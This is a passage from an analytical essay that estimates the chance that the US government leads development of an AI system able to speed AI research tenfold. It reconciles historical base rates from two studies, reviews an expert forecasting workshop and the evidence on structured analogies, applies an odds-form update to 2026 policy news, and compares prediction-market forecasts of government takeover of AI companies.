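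A different weakness of the plain average is that it gives some cases far more weight than others. Each class counts for a fifth of the average, so a technology in the class of five has a weight of 1/25, or 4%, while an AI model in the class of 13 has a weight of 1/65, or 1.5%. A technology in several classes counts several times. The atomic bomb is on the megaproject list and would also fit the ambitious and dual-use classes. If it were in all three, its weight would be about 7.6%, as much as five AI models combined.

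A forecaster could avoid this by counting each of the 35 innovations once. The smallest matching counts give 21 government-led places out of 42. Removing the seven duplicates leaves 14 to 21 government-led cases out of 35, or 40% to 60%, depending on who led the duplicated ones. This method can't measure the features separately, but it doesn't require guessing a baseline.

The gap between the highest and lowest classes is harder to attribute to chance. Megaprojects and past AI developments differ by about 55 points, with a standard error of about 18. The widest of the ten possible gaps among five classes tends to look large even by chance, but three standard errors is still a lot. Error here is more likely to come from how each list was compiled, including the cost filter that excludes most private technologies, than from chance.

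### Why one study gives 28% and the other 59%

The two figures have different denominators. The forum study's 28% is the share of important innovations anywhere in the world that the US government controlled. Innovations from abroad, such as the automobile, count in the denominator but usually not in the numerator. The IAPS figure is the share of American innovations that the US government led, because *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* forecasts who will build AIR-10 assuming that it first appears in the United States. The IAPS study also excluded several other entries on the forum study's list, such as the Standard Model and the human genome.

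The published totals allow a rough reconstruction of how one figure becomes the other. The reconstruction uses the smallest matching counts for the IAPS classes, which give 20 cases in the three categories that the two studies share. Governments led 11 of them.

| Step | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The forum study's rate | 7.7 / 27.5 | 28% |
| Remove foreign cases until 20 are left | 7.7 / 20 | 39% |
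| Use the IAPS codes for the three shared categories | 11 / 20 | 55% |
| Add megaprojects and AI, and average the five classes | 261% / 5 | 52% |
| Use the regression instead of the average | | 59% |

The second row assumes that the US government controlled none of the foreign cases. If so, limiting the list to American technologies accounts for about 11 points of the 31-point difference between the two studies.

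The largest step, from 39% to 55%, comes from how the cases were coded and which ones remain. The IAPS definition gives whole points where the forum study gave fractions. For example, the forum study counted the computer as 0.33, while ENIAC passes the IAPS test. This can raise the government-led share even though the IAPS definition requires the government to acquire the result as well as control the work. Some of the 11 cases may also be the same technology in two classes.

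Only the IAPS study includes megaprojects and AI. Adding these two classes lowers the average slightly, because the low rate for AI offsets the 78% rate for megaprojects. Megaprojects therefore don't explain why the IAPS figure is so much higher.

At the 90% level that the IAPS tool uses, the forum study's interval is about 16% to 44%, and the tool's is 21% to 88%. These intervals overlap a good deal, so the studies would hardly contradict each other even if they measured the same thing. But the overlap is not independent confirmation, because Anderson-Samways played a part in both studies.

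To move from one question to the other, a forecaster has to multiply by the chance that the United States gets there first:

P(US government leads the first system) = P(developed in the US) × P(government leads, given that it is developed in the US).

This ignores the small chance that the US government would lead a project based abroad. For the formula to turn 59% into 28%, the chance of American development would have to be 47%. That is probably too low for AI, since American companies train most of the leading models, though it may fit the past century's inventions. If we instead assume 80%, purely for illustration, the regression's 59% becomes 47%, and the 39% in the second row of the table becomes 31%.

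The denominator of the forum study's 28% already includes innovations that other countries developed first. Multiplying the 28% by 80% to account for foreign competition gives 22%, but counts that competition twice. If the forecast assumes that the system is American, an unadjusted 28% is too low because the denominator includes the foreign cases.

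## Adjusting the historical rate to the case at hand

To turn a historical rate into a forecast, a forecaster looks for differences between the present case and past ones, then raises or lowers the rate according to how much each difference affects whether government or private companies lead.

Starting from the historical rate instead of a first impression can greatly change a forecast. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how Daniel Kahneman helped design a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. Each member of his team predicted how long their proposal would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was probably below average. The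 project took eight years. Adjusting for a below-average team helps only if the starting point is the seven or more years that similar teams took, rather than the team's own guess of about two.

### The IAPS workshop

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney had a group make this adjustment. They listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked for the Defense Department, a national laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. Eleven people is enough by the usual standard, since adding members beyond about six to twelve improves a group's accuracy little. But more than half of those invited didn't take part, and people willing to spend three hours on this question may find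 a government project more plausible than others do.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts forecast separately, see each other's answers and revise. Unlike the original Delphi method, IDEA doesn't require the experts to reach a consensus. The workshop had six steps:

1. Participants had some training in forecasting and went over the definitions.
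2. Each of them entered a probability and the reasons for it, without seeing anyone else's.
3. They saw each other's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and could revise their own.
4. They saw the historical data and the regression tool, and could revise again.
5. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of their disagreements.
6. They entered final forecasts, which the organisers averaged.

For the main question, participants had to imagine that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by 31 December 2035 and give the probability that "this system is built and acquired via a USG [US government]-led project". A system counts as American if the main decision-makers are American people or companies, or if an American entity owns the intellectual property, even if the data centres are abroad. In principle, a trial could settle whether a system has reached AIR-10. Some research teams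 would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. In practice, a panel of experts would probably have to decide.

The average answer was 34%, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants also gave 90% intervals, which averaged 11% to 61%. Because a probability for a single event has no obvious margin of error, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked for the range in which the estimate of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would probably fall. The interval therefore measures how much participants thought better information could change their answers. Three more elaborate ways of combining the answers gave broadly similar results.

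The 34% is the chance that AIR-10 is government-led if it arrives by 2035 and is American. If there were a 60% chance of that condition being met (an invented figure), the chance of a government-led American AIR-10 by 2035 would be 0.6 × 0.34, or about 20%. Officials would have more time to act if the system arrived later, so 34% may be too low for a system that first appears in 2040.

Participants divided their forecasts among the five forms of government project. The third column shows each form's share of the total, calculated from the second column. The reasons are those that most participants mentioned.

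| Form | Probability | Share of government-led | Main reason for | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | 41% | Officials needn't pick a winner | Rival companies work together badly |
| Private contractor | 9% | 26% | The company gets money and perhaps legal protection | Officials would have to pick a winner |
| Government lab | 4% | 12% | Officials could ban private research and hire the staff | Government labs are far behind on computing and talent |
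| Nationalisation | 4% | 12% | A disaster could force quick action | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | 9% | An adversary might get very advanced AI | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |

Two-thirds of the 34% probability went to forms in which companies could cooperate willingly, so soldiers seizing a laboratory would account for a small part of it.

### What the historical data changed

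Eight of the eleven participants wrote that the historical data led them to raise their forecasts. But their initial forecasts predicted their final ones with an *R*² of 0.9, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop had little effect on anyone's views.

An *R*² of 0.9 doesn't establish this by itself, because it means only that a straight line fitted to the initial forecasts accounts for 90% of the variation in the final ones. Suppose three people start at 10%, 30% and 50%, and each adds 15 points after seeing the data. Their average rises from 30% to 45%, but *R*² is 1 because the gaps between their forecasts haven't changed. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also report that the changes were fairly small on average, which is better evidence.

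They also report that forecasts made after seeing the data had a correlation of 0.96 with the initial forecasts and 0.86 with the final ones. The *R*² of 0.9 between the initial and final forecasts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, so the final forecasts correlated more strongly with the initial ones than with those made after seeing the data. This would happen if some people changed their forecasts after seeing the data and partly reversed those changes after the discussion. With eleven people, it could also be noise.

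The effect of the historical data on forecasts can't be measured separately, because participants gained access to the data and to each other's forecasts in the same phase of the workshop. Their written comments are the only evidence that separates the two effects. A future workshop could show the data to a randomly chosen half of the group and compare the two halves' forecasts before anyone talks.

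The workshop also reversed the usual order of an outside-view forecast. Participants gave their own estimates before seeing the historical rates, as Kahneman's colleagues had. This was a reasonable way to test whether the data would change their minds, but it may also have kept their answers close to their initial beliefs.

Participants did not become more certain. Their average 90% interval was 48.9 percentage points wide at the start and 50.1 at the end. The two people with the lowest final forecasts still thought a government project unlikely, but they became less sure of it. Their intervals were 2% to 16% and 0% to 25% at the start, and 0% to 35% and 1% to 40% at the end.

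### Reasons for going below 59%

The group ended at 34%, 25 points below the regression tool's 59%. That adjustment was justified only if participants' reasons add information to the historical rate. A fact adds information to the extent that it differs from what was usual in the past cases. If it was just as true of most of them, the rate already includes its effect.

Timing is the best of the reasons. Four participants thought that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. Nothing in the five classes reflects how close private companies are to finishing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AIR-10 arrives by 2028, and that the government leads in 15% of those cases and in 50% of the later ones. The forecast is

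(0.5 × 15%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 32.5%.

If the chance of an early arrival rises to 80%, the forecast falls to 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show how people can disagree about who will build AIR-10 because they disagree about when it will be built. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. If the workshop participants also underestimated the speed of AI progress, they gave the government too much time, and the 34% forecast is somewhat too high.

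One participant made the related point that AIR-10 might not attract officials' attention, which is also new information. A nuclear explosion or a satellite overhead is unmistakable, whereas a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic research could happen inside a company with no public sign except faster product releases.

Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it. Lowering the historical rate of government development for this reason probably counts the same fact twice, since the historical data already code late purchases, such as the Army's purchase of a Wright airplane, as private development. To justify lowering the rate, a forecaster would need a reason to think late acquisition will be more common with AI than it was with past technologies.

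The most common reason, along with timing, was that officials would prefer to support private companies, because they believe in markets or lack expertise. The historical rate already partly reflects the belief in markets, since every case in the data comes from a country whose officials have usually said they preferred private enterprise, so only an unusually strong preference would be new information. A lack of expertise probably affects the form a government project takes more than whether there is one, as with the atomic bomb.

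A forecaster can also count the companies' lead twice. The 23% rate for past AI developments already reflects that lead, so a forecaster who gives that class extra weight and then subtracts another ten points because "companies are so far ahead" is reducing the estimate twice for the same reason. But the class covers decades of AI research. If companies are further ahead now than they were for most of that time, the rate does not fully reflect their current lead, and the difference can justify a further reduction.

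Cost can push the forecast either way, so a forecaster should settle on one net effect instead of adjusting for it twice.

The same test applies to reasons for a higher forecast, such as the rivalry with China that three participants mentioned. The historical rate already includes many wartime and Cold War projects, so only an unusually severe rivalry would justify a forecast above that rate.

This accounting gives good reasons for a final estimate below 59%, but they mainly concern timing and how inconspicuous AIR-10 might be. The number of people who mentioned a reason is a poor guide to how much it should count.

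### Evidence that past cases improve forecasts

All of this assumes that forecasters do better when they consult past cases. The evidence for this is encouraging, but it comes from very different questions.

In the simplest experiment, which Green and Armstrong summarise, the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take. Most were too optimistic. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they had described how those tasks related to the assignment, and twice the proportion of them finished by the time they had predicted.

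Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has the most data. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Nine out of ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and planners had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg proposed correcting new estimates with the record of old ones. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh in 2004, the base estimate was £255 million, or £320 million with the planners' own allowance for surprises. In the railway data, a project needed an extra 57% to have an 80% chance of staying within budget, which gave

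£255 million × 1.57 ≈ £400 million.

The city eventually opened a single line in 2014 for £776 million. Its route was partly different, so the comparison is imperfect, but the corrected figure was evidently not too pessimistic.

The 258 projects show that planners make a consistent mistake, but testing whether the correction works would require comparing corrected forecasts with later results, which they don't do. The correction is harder to apply to government leadership. Flyvbjerg could see which way planners erred and by how much because he had both their forecasts and the outcomes. Nobody has a collection of old forecasts about who would build the laser or the computer, so nobody knows whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate how often governments lead. Flyvbjerg also had costs for hundreds of projects, which give more information than a yes-or-no outcome for 35 cases.

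Green and Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, studied a question closer to what a government will decide. They wrote short, mostly disguised accounts of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, and two countries' quarrel over a dam. Experts chose the outcome of each conflict from a list of three to six. Some relied on unaided judgement. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to an option on the list. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the conflict an expert had rated most similar as that expert's forecast.

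| Method | Correct forecasts | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | |
| Unaided experts | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies | 46% | 97 |
| Structured analogies, two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the dam conflict and from 18% to 57% in a sports pay dispute. In the other six conflicts, the average improvement was under five percentage points.

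The experts were also not randomly assigned. Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from people whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who couldn't think of any. People who know of several similar disputes may understand disputes better, and that alone could explain part of the difference. This objection applies especially to the 60%, because it comes from a small group defined by what its members knew.

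After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own predictions, and 42% of these were correct, compared with 46% for the mechanical rule. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Experts who overrule their analogies may therefore do worse than if they had followed them, which is a reason to be wary of the gap between 59% and 34% in the workshop.

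But Green and Armstrong's rule followed the closest case, so it would not have produced 59%. Someone who regards past AI developments as the closest class would get 23%. Green and Armstrong also tried choosing the outcome that the most analogies supported, which is more like calculating a base rate. This was right 40% of the time, better than unaided judgement but worse than following the closest case. They tested only eight conflicts, so the gap between the two methods could be luck.

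The same research also suggests that experience and confidence help less than people expect. Specialists with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that unaided experts were right about a conflict 28% of the time when they were highly confident, and 41% of the time when their confidence was low. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that 62% of forecasts were correct when people acted out the roles of the parties. Nobody seems to have used role-playing to forecast who will build AIR-10, although it would suit a decision that depends on how a president, Congress and a few chief executives react to each other.

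The conflicts usually ended within months or a few years, and each had a few possible outcomes, similar to those of many earlier disputes. A forecast about AIR-10 has few close precedents, and it may not be possible to check it until 2035. The IDEA protocol is too new to have a long-run record, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies of the Delphi method's accuracy over decades.

### One update in odds form

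When a new fact arrives, there is an exact rule for changing a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the fact if the government will lead, divided by the probability of seeing it if a company will. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the government will lead, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

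The workshop's 34% can serve as the prior, meaning the probability before considering a new fact. That fact should be more recent than the workshop, so that participants could not have taken it into account. The fact used here is that in October 2026 Jay Clayton, the head of the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, presented its job as oversight and not as building a system. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he described the government as "the cop on the beat". He wants companies to report incidents and fix the harm their systems do, without "holding people back". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a similar remit, including a possible legal duty to report security breaches.

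Suppose the government will eventually lead. It could begin its project years from now, and officials might well try oversight first, so the chance of such a statement in 2026 might be 50%. If a company will lead, oversight is what one would expect, and the chance might be 80%. Both are assumptions. They give a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The prior odds are 0.34/0.66 ≈ 0.515, so the new odds are

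0.515 × 0.625 ≈ 0.322,

and the new probability is 0.322/1.322, or about 24%.

The table shows the result for other likelihood ratios and for two other priors, the rate for past AI developments and the tool's estimate.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior 23% | Prior 34% | Prior 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 17% | 37% |
| 0.625 | 16% | 24% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 32% | 56% |
| 1.2 | 26% | 38% | 63% |

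The prior matters more than Clayton's statement. A forecaster who starts with a 59% chance of government development and treats the statement as strong evidence of private development ends at 37%. That is still higher than the final estimate of a forecaster who starts at 23% and treats the statement as mild evidence of government development.

In the last row, the direction of the evidence depends on how the forecaster describes the event. "The task force's head talks about oversight" points to a company. "The President has set up a national task force on AI, with the Defense Secretary as a member" could point slightly towards the government, since governments that mean to take charge usually begin by organising themselves. Both descriptions are accurate, so the forecaster should describe the whole event at once and estimate one ratio for it.

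Forecasters can just as easily choose facts to fit a conclusion they have already reached. For example, someone who expects a government project could cite Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, who said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading laboratories (Fortune, 2026). But a chief executive warning his peers might say this whether the government or private companies end up developing the technology, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. A ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability of a government project only from 34% to 36%.

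Multiplying several ratios is safe only if the facts are independent once we know who will lead. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 also suggests that the White House prefers oversight, as does its voluntary scheme for testing new models. Giving all three facts a ratio of 0.625 and multiplying them lowers the probability from 34% to 11%. But a single decision by the President to leave development to companies could explain all three, in which case the second and third add little and the probability should stay much closer to the 24% that the first fact alone gives.

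The same arithmetic shows how strong the workshop's reasons had to be. Going from 59% to 34% takes a combined ratio of about 0.36, as if everything participants knew about the present were nearly three times as likely under private development as under government development. Going from the 23% for past AI developments to 34% takes a ratio of about 1.7, a shift toward government development. Participants never had to state such a ratio, and asking for one would make it easier to see where they disagree.

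### Forecasts since the workshop

By late 2026 nobody had reported an AIR-10 system. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's research pace, and AIR-10 requires a tenfold acceleration. The workshop's forecast is therefore unresolved. Either outcome would be only weak evidence of its accuracy, because even a correct 34% forecast would be followed by a "no" about two times out of three.

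Newer forecasts mostly concern government control of companies. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029. By June 2026, the forecast had risen to 23%.

Traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, put the chance higher. They bet on whether the government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) recorded 37% on 18 March, and Octagon AI later showed 40%, after the price had moved between 34% and 43%.

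Kalshi's deadline is a year later, which explains some of the difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 23% chance over the two and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2028 implies about 31% by the end of 2029. The remaining nine points could come from the wording, the people who trade there, or a belief that a takeover is more likely in 2029 than in earlier years.

The wording of a question can change the forecast considerably. A smaller question on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* gave a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" of at least one leading AI company and a 40% chance of "hard nationalization". Only two people had answered, so these percentages are weak evidence of how likely either outcome is.

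The most surprising figure is 57%, from a thinly traded play-money market called *Will the USG centralize frontier AI development in a single government project?* Its conditions are stricter than the workshop's in most respects. The government must provide most of the money and have full executive control, and no private American company may still be competing. But the project doesn't have to produce the first AIR-10, only to exist before the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 25%, which could be decades away or never come. A forecaster could believe both 57% and 34%, though the traders had little at stake and may not have thought hard about the conditions or the deadline.

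Even Kalshi's 40% is compatible with the workshop's low figures for coercive projects. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a takeover before 2030. Suppose also that half of such takeovers involve the company that would have built AIR-10 first, that 60% of those happen before the system is finished, and that the government keeps control until completion in half of the remaining cases. The chance that a takeover leads to a government-led AIR-10 is then

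0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6%.

Workshop participants gave a combined 8% to nationalisation and government laboratories, the two forms a takeover would most naturally take. Most of their 34% came from consortia and contracts, which might not count as the government taking control under either the Metaculus question about control or the Kalshi market.
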